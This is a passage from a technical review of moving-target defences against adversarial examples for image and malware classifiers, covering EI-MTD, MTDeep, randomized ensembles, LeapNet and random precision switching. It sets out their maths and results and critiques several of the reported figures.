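The results for fMTD, *DeepMTD* and Sardino come from overlapping teams centred on Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. LeapNet, a later defence that changes how it processes each input, was compared with Sardino. The closest to an independent check of the general approach is *Toward Effective Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial AI* (Martin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), which tested a defence that combined an ensemble of different networks with random shifts and rotations of the input and a random choice of output. The defence failed against a white-box attacker, who could get around the random outputs by crafting adversarial examples on a substitute with no randomness. The team found that their networks were not diverse enough, and concluded that success against black-box attacks depends crucially on adversarial examples transferring poorly between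 models.

Martin and colleagues' result agrees with the jump in transfer from 7% to 51% in *DeepMTD*, but it does not show that fMTD or Sardino would fail, because they did not test networks that a device generates for itself. Before adopting either system, an engineer should measure transfer between freshly made networks, using examples crafted on a large set of the attacker's own copies at a stated budget such as 8/255. The static baseline should get as much memory and running time as the whole ensemble, including Sardino's hypernetwork. Both systems should have to label every image without an operator.

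## Rotating different models across edge nodes

fMTD and Sardino make networks that all share one design, and an attack on one network often works on another. *EI-MTD* (Qian et al., 2020; journal version in *ACM Transactions on Privacy and Security*, 2022) proposed rotating among networks with different designs, each on its own small computer. The defence is meant to counter an attacker who cannot inspect the networks and instead makes adversarial examples with a substitute model.

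The system has three stages:

1. Engineers train six small networks, the students, to imitate a large robust ResNet-101, the teacher. A penalty discourages the students from sharing weaknesses.
2. Each student goes onto a separate edge node.
3. For each image, a controller picks a node at random, using probabilities worked out in advance, and forwards the image to it. That node's label is the final answer.

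The test bed used six Raspberry Pis connected over Bluetooth as nodes and a PC as the controller. The student models included two widths of MobileNetV2 (1.0 and 0.75), ShuffleNetV2-0.5 and SqueezeNet-1.1, all designed for phones and other small devices. Only one small network processes each image, whereas fMTD runs between three and 20.

### Training the students to fail differently

The students learn from the teacher's probabilities, which a setting called the temperature, $T$, makes softer. If the teacher gives class $i$ a score $z_i$, its probability is

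$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

Suppose the teacher's scores for cat, dog and lorry are 6, 4 and 0. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.2%, and at $T = 5$ they are 51%, 34% and 15%. A higher temperature makes it easier for the student to learn which wrong classes the teacher scores higher, but at very high temperatures all the classes have nearly the same probability.

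High temperatures can also cause gradient masking. A network trained to match hard labels at a high temperature learns very large scores. When it runs at $T = 1$, its probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient nearly vanishes. If robust accuracy rises with $T$, an engineer should therefore repeat the test with an attack that uses the raw scores, such as Carlini–Wagner.

To make the students differ, EI-MTD uses a penalty that Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, introduced. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of student $a$'s loss with respect to the input image. This is the direction in which a small change to the image harms that student most. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The students train together on an objective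 of the form

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{a=1}^{N} L_{\text{distil}}(a) \;+\; \lambda \,\log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(g_a, g_b)\big),$$

where $L_{\text{distil}}$ is the distillation loss, $N$ is the number of students and $\lambda$ is the diversity weight. The second term is a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine similarity between any two students, so training works hardest on the most similar pair.

Six gradients cannot all point in opposite directions, as two can. The lowest cosine similarity that every pair can share is −1/5, an angle of about 102°. With 15 pairs, the penalty ranges from 3.71 when all the gradients are identical to 2.51 when every pair is at −1/5.

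Rotating between models whose gradients are at right angles may give no protection under the max norm. Suppose two linear classifiers take 32 by 32 colour images, which have 3,072 input values. One has weights of ±0.01 on the first 1,536 values and ignores the rest, while the other uses only the second half in the same way, so the cosine similarity of their gradients is 0. A max-norm attacker can change every value at once by up to 8/255, so a single perturbation can shift both scores by 1,536 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.48, as much as an attack on either classifier alone could.

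The penalty also uses only the gradient at the original image, whereas PGD takes further steps from there. If the gradients change quickly, two students whose gradients differ at the original image may still share a weakness a few steps away. *LOTOS* (2024), a later method for training ensembles, cites work showing that the gradients must also change slowly as the input changes. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) notes that stronger attacks later broke the original gradient-diversity defence.

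### What the diversity penalty costs

A larger $\lambda$ improves robustness to transferred attacks but lowers clean accuracy. Kariyappa and Qureshi measured this on CIFAR-10 with groups of five networks that combined their outputs. The attacker knew the architecture and training data, and made adversarial examples on five substitute networks. The table gives accuracy for a small convolutional design under the most successful of five attacks.

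| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.03 | Accuracy at ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| With the diversity penalty | 82.4% | 35.0% | 5.6% |
| On other networks' adversarial examples | 82.9% | 59.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 80.5% | 66.9% | 54.2% |

The penalty clearly helped at a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), but training on adversarial examples from other networks helped much more and reduced clean accuracy slightly less. At the larger budget, the penalty alone barely helped. These results support adding the penalty to adversarial training rather than using it alone, which is consistent with EI-MTD's use of a robust teacher. The networks combined their outputs, so the figures do not show how well a single network chosen at random would do.

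The penalty works poorly with ReLU, a common component that outputs zero for any negative input. ReLU fills the gradients with zeros, which leaves the penalty little to adjust. Kariyappa and Qureshi replaced ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through. MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and SqueezeNet all use ReLU or a close relative in their standard forms, so the same change is worth considering when reusing EI-MTD's training method.

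### Choosing the probabilities

Picking every node with equal probability uses weak networks as often as strong ones. EI-MTD instead calculates the selection probabilities with a Bayesian Stackelberg game. In this game, the defender commits to the probabilities first, and an attacker sees them before picking the attack that works best against them. The game is Bayesian because the defender knows that a user is an attacker with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise honest, but not which type is present. The design suits Kerckhoffs's principle, because only the individual draw is secret.

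Let $x_n$ be the probability of choosing network $n$, $c_n$ its clean accuracy and $a_{n,u}$ its accuracy under attack $u$. The defender solves

$$\max_{x}\; (1-\alpha)\sum_n x_n c_n \;+\; \alpha \,\min_u \sum_n x_n\, a_{n,u},$$

with probabilities that are not negative and add up to 1. The values $a_{n,u}$ form the payoff table. Engineers fill it in by running each attack against each network, and a standard linear-programming solver then finds the best probabilities almost instantly.

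*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) used the same game three years earlier, without edge nodes or a diversity penalty. Its smallest example has three networks that classify handwritten digits: a convolutional network (CNN), a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN). The attacker can run FGSM on any one of them, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The first three rows below show the paper's measured accuracies, and the last two are averages calculated from them.

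| Network used | FGSM made on CNN | FGSM made on MLP | FGSM made on HRNN | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 11.6% | 47.5% | 74.7% | 11.6% |
| MLP | 36.4% | 2.0% | 38.1% | 2.0% |
| HRNN | 35.7% | 24.1% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Each a third of the time | 27.9% | 24.5% | 40.8% | 24.5% |
| CNN 27.4%, MLP 6.1%, HRNN 66.5% | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% |

The best probabilities for choosing each model make all three attacks equally effective. If the defender used the HRNN more often, accuracy would rise against the attack made on the CNN but fall against the one made on the HRNN, so the attacker would switch to the HRNN attack. The defender rarely uses the MLP because it is weak against the attack made on it and not much better than the other models against the other two attacks.

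Rotation works better when each attack affects only one network. Sengupta and colleagues call this differential immunity. For each attack $u$, let $h_u$ be the percentage of images on which it fools the most vulnerable network, and $l_u$ the percentage for the least vulnerable one. The measure is then

$$\delta = \min_u \frac{h_u - l_u + 1}{h_u + 1}.$$

The three networks that classify digits score only 0.29 out of 1, although their designs differ far more than those of EI-MTD's student models. The measure compares only the most and least affected networks, so one resistant network can raise a large pool's score even if each attack fools all the others.

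Sengupta and colleagues tested six networks against universal perturbations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The best mixture of these networks had 42% accuracy in the worst case, compared with 22% for the best single network. By their figures, the mixture's accuracy on clean images was about 91.7%, compared with 95.5% for the most accurate network.

A third MTDeep result shows how fragile such calculations can be. After adversarial training on digits, the CNN alone misclassified 20% of attacked images in its worst case, but Sengupta and colleagues report 24% for the supposedly optimal mixture. The optimal mixture cannot do worse than the CNN alone, because always using the CNN is one of the options. Solving their payoff table gives an error of about 16%, with the CNN chosen 60% of the time and the MLP 40%. Choosing all three models equally often gives about 23%, so the printed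 24% may be the figure for equal selection. Sengupta and colleagues also tested the decisive attack on only 20 images. The CNN classified 16 correctly and the MLP 18, and a difference of two images is too small to base a switching policy on.

### The EI-MTD payoff table

The following guarantees are calculated from the PGD table that Qian and colleagues published for EI-MTD. Each figure is the lowest accuracy over the attacks in the table when every image is adversarial ($\alpha = 1$).

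| Selection rule | Guaranteed accuracy under the listed PGD attacks |
|---|---|
| Best single student (SqueezeNet-1.1) | 31.1% |
| Published probabilities: 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.09, 0.14, 0.31 | about 40.6% |
| Exact optimum: MobileNetV2-0.75 at 0.273, ShuffleNetV2-0.5 at 0.287, SqueezeNet-1.1 at 0.440 | about 41.5% |

Rotation therefore gains about ten points over the best student if the attacker uses only the listed attacks. The published probabilities are close to optimal for this table, but not exactly optimal. Qian and colleagues do not say which attack they calculated the probabilities for, so the difference may not be an error.

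The optimum leaves three of the six Raspberry Pis idle and sends 44% of images to one node. If all the nodes are equally fast, that node limits the system to about 2.3 times the throughput of a single Pi. The published probabilities send at most 31% of images to any node, which raises that limit to about 3.2 times. For a busy system, the extra throughput may matter more than 0.9 points of accuracy under attack.

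The optimum mixture has a clean accuracy of about 65.1%, compared with 68.9% for MobileNetV2-1.0. If every image is an attack, the mixture is about 15 points better than MobileNetV2-1.0 in the worst case. It therefore becomes the better choice when

$$15\,\alpha > 3.8\,(1-\alpha),$$

or once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.20. If one image in a hundred is adversarial, the mixture costs about 3.8 points on the other 99 and gains 15 on that one, a net loss of about 3.6 points overall. A mixture calculated for a smaller $\alpha$ would lean towards the more accurate students and could start to pay off earlier. A camera that almost never faces an attack should still use one network.

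### Why random selection cannot beat every member

Suppose a tester sends the same set of images to every network, and network $n$ labels a share $A_n$ correctly. If the system picks network $n$ with probability $x_n$, independently of the image, its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_n x_n A_n \;\le\; \max_n A_n .$$

The expected accuracy of random selection is an average of the members' accuracies, so it cannot exceed that of the best member on a fixed set of images, whatever mix of clean and adversarial images the set contains.

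This is consistent with the game, where the attacker chooses a different attack for each defence, so the 31.1% and the 41.5% may come from different images. In the digit example, the mixture has 29.2% accuracy against the attack made on the CNN, while the MLP alone has 36.4%. The mixture is better only because the attacker would attack the MLP if the defender always used it.

Qian and colleagues report that EI-MTD was about 15% more accurate than every individual student at every value of $\alpha$. That cannot be right if all the systems received the same images. At $\alpha = 0$ there are no attacks and EI-MTD uses a single fixed model, so its lead over that model should be zero. It could have a lead there only if the comparison models were different from the students in the pool. Even at $\alpha = 1$, with the attacker free to respond to each defence, the PGD table supports a lead of only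 about ten points over the best student.

A vote among several networks can be more accurate than any one of them, because the majority may be right even when some networks are wrong. *HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) chooses several models at random for each input and aggregates their predictions. Its accuracy is therefore not limited to the models' average, as it would be if it chose only one at random, but it has to run several networks on each image.

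### One image made to fool the whole pool

Each attack in EI-MTD's table comes from one substitute model. The table does not include attacks that optimise a single image against all six students, or against six substitutes for them. Including such attacks could lower the guarantee considerably, as tests on other random pools show.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) made the best-known case for random selection in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They proved that, under their assumptions about the attacker, for any fixed classifier there is a randomised one that does better. Their pool has two networks, one with ordinary adversarial training and the other trained on examples that fool the first. They reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

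Dbouk and Shanbhag then tested this method with an attack built for random pools. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, together with results from their 2023 follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*.

| Random pool | One adversarially trained network | Pool under adaptive PGD | Pool under the attack built for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot method, 2 × ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
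| Pinot method, 2 × MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| DVERGE, 3 × ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 43.4% | 14.9% |
| Trained independently, 5 × ResNet-20 | 42.0% | – | 45.8% |
| BARRE, 5 × ResNet-20 | 42.0% | – | 47.4% |
| BARRE, 5 × MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | – | 49.9% |

The two studies attacked the single network in different ways, so its scores are comparable only within a row. For all five architectures in the 2022 study, the Pinot pools scored about 9 to 15 points higher than one adversarially trained network under adaptive PGD, but 3 to 6 points lower under the stronger attack.

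The DVERGE result matters most for EI-MTD. DVERGE trains networks so that adversarial examples do not transfer between them. Each network correctly labelled about 87% of the examples made on another, but none of those made on itself. A payoff table built from those numbers would give about 58% accuracy for equal selection, since two of the three networks resist any given attack (2/3 × 87%). When each image was made against the whole pool, accuracy was only 14.9%. The transfer figures may be for a slightly different budget, but the gap is large enough to show that low transfer between pairs is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who targets every network together.

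### When random selection really helps

The 2023 paper also works out exactly when random selection helps against an attacker who may use any perturbation within the budget. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the robust errors of two networks. Let $q$ be the share of images for which the attacker can fool either network, but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. On those images the attacker has to guess which network is active. If $q > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$, the best policy is to choose each network half the time, and the error is

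$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - q).$$

Otherwise the system should always use the better network. For example, with errors of 50% and 60%, $q$ must exceed 10% before rotation helps. At $q = 20\%$ the error is 45%, five points lower than with the first network alone.

This explains why the Pinot pools failed. Their second network has no robustness to attacks made directly on it, so $\eta_2$ is 100%. The first ResNet-20 has an error of about 54%, so $q$ would have to exceed 46%. This would require that at least 84% of the images on which the attacker can fool the first network need a different perturbation to fool the second. Adversarial examples usually transfer too well for that. A pool should therefore contain networks of similar robustness, and adding a weak network for variety may do harm.

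For larger pools, the lowest possible error is the smallest value of $\eta_k/k$, with the networks ordered from most to least robust. Six completely vulnerable networks could in theory have an error of 1/6, or 83% robust accuracy, if no perturbation fooled more than one of them. The DVERGE pool reached 14.9% robust accuracy, against a theoretical limit of 67%. A random pool is never less robust than its worst member, but averaging the networks' outputs does not guarantee this.

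The theory also gives reason to doubt finely tuned probabilities. For three networks and an unrestricted attacker, one of a short list of simple mixtures is always optimal. The list includes using two networks half the time each, using all three equally, and using one half the time and the other two a quarter each. MTDeep's mixture of 27.4%, 6.1% and 66.5% is optimal only because its attacker is limited to three attacks.

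Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design BARRE, which gives the first network ordinary adversarial training. Each new network then starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on examples made against the whole pool, including itself. BARRE gained 3.4 to 5.4 points over a single network on CIFAR-10, with no loss of clean accuracy. Five ResNet-20s trained independently from different random starting points already gave 3.8 of those points, so most of the benefit came without any special method for making the networks differ.

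These gains are smaller than the earlier papers claimed, but they persisted under an attack on the whole pool. Each image still needs only one network, so the number of operations does not rise. The device has to store five networks, though, so the static baseline is allowed as much memory as all five. Encouragingly, the ResNet-20 pool had 47.4% robust accuracy with 81 million operations per image, while a single MobileNetV1 had 46.2% with 312 million. But the MobileNetV1 was more accurate on clean images, at 79.0% against 76.3%.

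The missing experiment for EI-MTD is to attack all six students together at 8/255, recalculate the probabilities with that attack included, and compare the pool with a single student that had direct adversarial training.

### Tests of rotation in malware detection

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tests MTDeep and three other moving target defences on malware classifiers. These classifiers decide whether a program is malicious from a list of its features, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker adds or removes features without breaking the program. The switching methods are the same as those used for image classifiers, although the attacker changes features instead of pixels.

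MTDeep's calculation always chose a single model in these tests, so the defence never switched between models. This choice is correct when one model does best against the listed attacks, but an adversarial program that evaded MTDeep once did so again in all 100 repeats. The same was true of *DeepMTD*, which makes new models only when the device is idle and whose labels hardly varied.

In the most successful attack that relied on substitute models, the attacker trained four very different ones (a decision tree, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine) and kept only the examples that fooled at least three of them. On two sets of Android programs, the peak evasion rate was about 96%. This rate excludes examples that failed against the substitutes, so it is higher than the success rate over all programs would be. The attackers did not know they faced a moving target defence,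 and some needed no more than about 100 queries to build good substitutes. Attackers who skipped the substitutes and kept changing a program until the defence accepted it did better still, with peak evasion rates of 91% to 100% on the Android and Windows datasets.

StratDef, a defence that rotates among different families of models, did better. In one set of tests, adversarial examples that succeeded once succeeded again 95% of the time on one Android dataset, 65% on the other and 53% on Windows programs. Rashid and Such therefore recommend mixing families. EI-MTD's student models are all small convolutional networks, and Qian and colleagues trained them from one teacher, so they may be more similar than their names suggest. There are few accurate alternatives for photographs, since decision trees and support vector machines usually classify raw images badly.

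Repeated attempts also help the attacker, as with any system that randomly picks a new network for each image. Against the optimal EI-MTD mixture, an example that fools only SqueezeNet-1.1 would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

Another weakness of fixed pools is that attackers can study them for as long as they stay in service. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes a pool of networks that operators renew periodically, so that an attacker's knowledge of the old ones goes out of date. EI-MTD could do the same by distilling new students in a data centre and sending them to the nodes. This would help only if attacks on the old students transferred poorly to the new ones, which is less likely because they share a teacher.

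### The cost of the controller

EI-MTD sends every image over a network before any node can classify it, and Qian and colleagues give no latency figures. Their Bluetooth links were probably slow. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for these student models, is about 150 KB. Classic Bluetooth carries around 2 megabits of useful data a second at best, so sending one image would take about 0.6 seconds. A compressed 20 KB version would take about 80 ms, more than twice as long as a 33 ms frame. Wi-Fi or a cable would be much faster, but the delay would still vary with traffic.

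The controller is also a single point of failure. If it stops, all six nodes become useless, and an attacker who takes it over can choose the weakest student for every image or return false labels. An attacker can also jam the link to one node. If the controller responds by dropping that node, the attacker has changed the mixture without breaking into anything. After dropping a node, the controller should recalculate the probabilities for the remaining nodes instead of spreading the lost share evenly.

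A simpler arrangement would not use the network at all. Standard models of this type have roughly one to four million parameters, so six of them need less than 100 MB even at four bytes per parameter. Every Raspberry Pi 5 has at least 1 GB of memory, so each device could store all six students, pick one at random and run it locally. Someone who stole the device would get all six models, but the defence should withstand an attacker who has them anyway.

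Running the robust ResNet-101 teacher on the test bed's PC might be an even stronger static baseline. Every image already passes through the PC, which probably has enough computing power. If the teacher is more accurate than the students on both clean and attacked images, as large robust networks usually are, the six Raspberry Pis would be unnecessary.

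## Changing the layers, depth or precision used for each input

A device can run one network in different versions by skipping some layers, stopping partway through, or doing the arithmetic with fewer bits, all using the same stored weights. This suits small devices, because a chip without room for EI-MTD's six student models might still run one network at five precisions. However, because the versions share their weights, an adversarial example made for one may well fool the others.

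### How LeapNet skips layers

In *Dynamic Layer Routing Defense for Real-Time Embedded Vision* (2025), Ma, Luo and colleagues built LeapNet, which runs a different random selection of layers for each image. LeapNet works on residual networks such as ResNet-18, where each block of layers adds a correction to its input. If the device skips a block, the input passes through unchanged and the next block can still use it. ResNet-18 has eight blocks, so there are at most 2⁸ = 256 routes through it.

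Skipping blocks blindly ruins the network. In a test on Belgian road signs, it cut a ResNet-34's clean accuracy from 97.7% to between 7% and 10%. LeapNet therefore uses a small decision network, with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, to choose the odds:

1. The decision network takes the image and outputs a probability $p_n$ for each block $n$.
2. The device draws a random number for each block and runs the block with probability $p_n$.
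3. The image passes through the selected blocks, and the last layer gives the label.

If $a_n$ is 1 when block $n$ runs and 0 when the device skips it, the probability of a whole route $a$ through $N$ blocks is

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p_n^{a_n}(1-p_n)^{1-a_n}.$$

The same image can take a different route through the network each time, and the probability of running each skippable layer determines how predictable that route is. If every probability is 0.5, all 256 routes are equally likely. If every probability is 0.9, the device runs the full network 43% of the time, so an attacker who targets the full network will often have guessed the route.

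### Training for short, unpredictable routes

The decision network learns by trial and error. In training it draws a route, and a reward $R$ scores the result. If $k$ of the $N$ blocks ran and the label is correct, the reward is

$$R = 1 - \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^2 .$$

If the label is wrong, the reward is $-\gamma$, and a larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on accuracy and less on speed. With eight blocks, a correct label earns 0.94 if two blocks ran, 0.75 if four ran and nothing if all eight ran. Training minimises

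$$J_1 = -R\,\log \pi(a \mid x),$$

which makes well-rewarded routes more likely and routes with wrong labels less likely. On its own, this loss tends to push each probability towards 0 or 1, until the device takes nearly the same route every time. A second term counters this by favouring high entropy, a measure of unpredictability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(p_n \log p_n + (1-p_n)\log(1-p_n)\big).$$

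The entropy is highest when every $p_n$ is 0.5. In the first stage of training, the ResNet's weights stay fixed and the decision network minimises $J_1 - \alpha_H H$, where $\alpha_H$ sets the weight of the entropy. In the second stage, both networks train together on

$$J_1 - \alpha_H H + \beta J_3 ,$$

where $J_3$ is the ResNet's ordinary classification loss on the route drawn. This stage teaches the ResNet to cope with missing blocks. (The paper prints a plus sign before the entropy term, which would make routes more predictable if the weight is positive. The minus sign fits its stated aim.)

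None of these terms uses adversarial examples, so any robustness must come from the random routes or perhaps from a side effect of training with blocks missing. Training took 818 seconds on a desktop graphics card, compared with 1,154 seconds for adversarial training with FGSM.

On German road signs, the undefended ResNet-18 had 98.5% clean accuracy and the basic version of LeapNet, LeapNet-1, had 97.3%. On a Jetson Orin, the average time per image fell from 10.6 ms to 6.8 ms, of which the decision network took 1.3 ms. LeapNet does not save memory, because the device still has to store every block. The stored model grew from 42.7 to 43.4 MB, and peak memory use stayed at about 186 MB.

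### Meeting a latency target

LeapNet-2 adds a target time, which the device can change while running. The target goes into the decision network along with the image, and the network adjusts its probabilities to match. To train it, Ma, Luo and colleagues timed different routes on the device and fitted a linear formula, with a fixed time $c_0$ and an extra time $c_n$ for each block. The average time over all the random routes is then

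$$\bar{t} = c_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n p_n .$$

If three blocks take 1 ms each and run with probabilities 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5, they add 1.7 ms on average, which can be calculated without simulating all eight routes. An extra loss, $J_4$, penalises the squared difference between the average time $\bar t$ and the target. A small neural network predicted the time of individual routes more accurately than the linear formula, but the linear formula better predicted the averages, which training relies on.

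When the team lowered the Orin's power from 50 W to 30 W and then 15 W, the average time stayed close to the target, but individual frames still varied. LeapNet-2 can take between 4.5 and 10.8 ms per frame on the Orin. If its eight blocks take equal time and each runs on half the frames, the average is about 7.7 ms, but roughly one frame in seven takes at least 1.6 ms longer. The team acknowledges that the design may not suit systems with a strict limit on every frame. An engineer could set the target a few milliseconds below the limit, though this would reduce accuracy somewhat.

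LeapNet-2's clean accuracy on German road signs was 96.2%. Its robust accuracy was 0.4 to 10.9 points lower than LeapNet-1's, partly because fewer routes met the target. In a driving system tested with recorded road video, LeapNet-2 ran every block at a target of 20 frames a second and skipped every block it could at 50. Each of these targets left only one route, so the defence had no randomness.

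An attacker could push the system towards the fast extreme by adding objects that look like signs, because LeapNet-2, like Sardino, gives each sign less time when a frame contains more of them. As the number of objects per frame rose in a stress test, the share of blocks that ran fell from 54% to 9%. The frame rate held steady, but classification on so few blocks is poor. In another test, clean accuracy was close to 90% with a fifth of the blocks and fell to 60% with almost none. The team suggests setting a minimum number of blocks, which would protect accuracy but let crowded frames run late.

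### How well LeapNet resists attacks

The tests mainly compare LeapNet with BlockDrop, an older method that also skips blocks but always skips the same ones for a given image. The table shows accuracy under FGSM, first for attacks that do not account for the defence and then for adaptive attacks, which do.

| Images | Defence | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
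| CIFAR-10 | BlockDrop | 61.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeapNet-1 | 61.0% | 57.7% |
| German road signs | None | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| German road signs | BlockDrop | 85.6% | 22.3% |
| German road signs | LeapNet-1 | 79.2% | 71.6% |

Against an attacker who knows the design, BlockDrop did worse on road signs than no defence. LeapNet-1 lost much less, which supports the idea that random routes are harder to attack than fixed ones.

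A later test on road signs is harder to explain, because LeapNet-1 improved on the undefended network by 33.9 points under PGD but by only 3.5 points under FGSM. PGD is normally the stronger attack, so a defence that moved the decision boundaries away from the images should help against both. If each step of PGD uses the gradient of a new random route, the steps may partly cancel out, which cannot happen with FGSM's single step. The pattern is therefore a possible sign of gradient masking. The 3.5-point gain is also far below the 34.4 points in the table for FGSM on the same kind of images. Ma, Luo and colleagues give no perturbation budget for either FGSM result, and a difference in budget may explain the discrepancy.

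None of the attacks in the paper averages the gradient over many sampled routes, which would show how much of the gain is real. The paper cites work that broke other random defences by attacking the whole set of random choices, but applies the criticism only to those defences. It argues that an attacker who sees the current route has too little time to use it. But an averaging attack does not need to know the current route, and ResNet-18 has only 256 routes, so an attacker could calculate the average exactly. This might take about a second per attack step on a desktop graphics card.

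LeapNet-1 also did well under the Square attack, which uses no gradients. When all the methods were adversarially trained with FGSM, it scored up to 40.6 points higher on Belgian road signs than the same network without random routes. This gain could again come from noise added by the random routes, which an attacker can average out by repeating each query.

The comparisons with other defences also favour LeapNet. Adversarial training did better than LeapNet under FGSM and worse under most other attacks, but it used only FGSM examples, which often gives little protection from PGD. The comparison with Sardino used Sardino's original three-layer classifiers, because the method does not scale to a ResNet-18. The comparisons omit a static baseline, a ResNet-18 trained on PGD examples. It would take 10.6 ms on the Orin, well within a 33 ms frame, and its running time would be the same for every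 image.

### Switching precision at random

Random precision switching keeps all the layers and changes how many bits the device uses for the weights and for the values that pass between layers. The device stores the weights once, draws a number of bits $b$ for each image, and rounds to $2^b$ levels. For values between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the gap between levels is

$$S_b = \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{2^b - 1}.$$

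Going from 8 bits to 4 over the same range makes the gap between adjacent weight values 17 times as wide. An attacker who has the weights may still not know how the device will round them for the next image.

The defence depends on adversarial examples transferring poorly between precisions. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) reported very poor transfer and suggested two explanations. In quantisation shift, rounding erases or enlarges a small perturbation. In gradient misalignment, the perturbation direction that does the most harm at one precision does less at another.

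The linear classifier from the first section suggests that rounding the input is not enough to stop an attack. At 4 bits, a colour value between 0 and 255 has 16 levels, 17 steps apart. After rounding, an eight-step change either disappears or moves the value to the next level. If the original values are spread evenly, the value moves in 8 cases out of 17, so the average change is still eight steps. Over 3,072 values, the score shifts by about 0.96, as it did before rounding, with a typical variation of 0.02. Poor transfer in real networks must therefore come mainly from rounding the weights and inner values, or from the way researchers ran the attacks. The 2019 work warns that rounding the inner values can cause severe gradient masking. An attack that fails to find good examples at one precision will transfer badly to another.

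*Any-Precision Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested a single network that can run at five precisions. The table shows its accuracy on FGSM examples with a small budget of 0.007, or about 1.8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Attack made at | Run at 1 bit | 2 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 75.7% | 83.9% | 84.8% | 84.9% | 84.3% |
| 2 bits | 79.5% | 74.9% | 78.2% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
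| 4 bits | 81.2% | 78.2% | 72.9% | 74.3% | 75.9% |
| 8 bits | 81.6% | 78.7% | 74.3% | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| 32 bits | 82.0% | 80.5% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 75.4% |

Accuracy is always lowest when the attack and the device use the same precision, so switching precision helps. But attacks transfer well between 4 and 8 bits, which are the most useful precisions on small chips. If the device chose between those two at random, its worst-case accuracy in this table would be 73.6%, only 0.3 points better than always using 8 bits. Choosing all five precisions equally often gives 76.5%, compared with 75.7% for always using 1 bit. The best mixture, roughly 1 bit for 60% of images and 32 bits for the rest, gives about 79.1%. These figures assume an attacker who targets one precision at a time with a single-step attack.

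*Double-Win Quant* (2021) makes a stronger case for switching. It found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between precisions when a network is trained on such examples and then rounded. Its method also draws a random precision during training to reduce transfer further, and the paper reports much higher robustness than that of full-precision networks. Starting from a robust network is sensible because the random draw then adds to existing protection. However, Costa and Pinto's tests of 8-bit networks showed that transfer between precisions depends heavily on the attack. An attacker can also prepare for switching by fine-tuning a substitute model at several precisions, so that the examples suit whichever one the device draws.

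Low precision offers little protection against adversarial patches, such as stickers. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), one kind of patch still fooled two image networks more than half the time at 2 bits, and a second kind fooled a ResNet-34 49.9% of the time at the same precision. If an attacker can make one patch that works at every precision, randomly switching precision will not stop it.

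### The hardware for switching

Most processors do not run faster when the weights have fewer bits. A chip with 8-bit multipliers has to put a 4-bit number into an 8-bit slot, so the multiplication takes just as long. To benefit, the chip needs multipliers that can change precision, for instance by combining several small units for an 8-bit multiplication and using them separately for 4-bit ones.

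The work in a simple multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit multiplication takes about a quarter of the work of an 8-bit one. If the device picks 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 bits equally often, the average work is about 59% of that at 8 bits. The real energy saving would be smaller, because the flexible circuits use extra energy and the chip still has to move the data, which can take much longer than the computation, as on the MAX78000.

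Switching precision saves storage, because a chip with no room for a second image network could get a 4-bit version of the first by rounding the weights it already has. The device also picks its precision at random, regardless of the input, so an attacker cannot force it to use its slowest setting.

### Early exits and "Triple Wins"

In an early-exit network, small classifiers branch off partway through the main one. After each branch, the device checks how certain the answer is and stops if it is certain enough. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Triple Wins*, used this design to try to improve accuracy, robustness and efficiency together. They measure certainty by the entropy of the output probabilities $y_c$:

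$$-\sum_c y_c \log y_c .$$

The entropy of an output is 0 when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. In a version of ResNet-38 with six extra exits, the first three thresholds are 0.32, 0.36 and 0.39. An output with 95% on one class and the rest spread evenly has an entropy of 0.31, which is below the first threshold, so the image leaves at the first exit. At 90% the entropy is 0.54, so the image continues and, if its output does not change, leaves at the fourth exit, where the threshold is 0.83. The same image always takes the same route.

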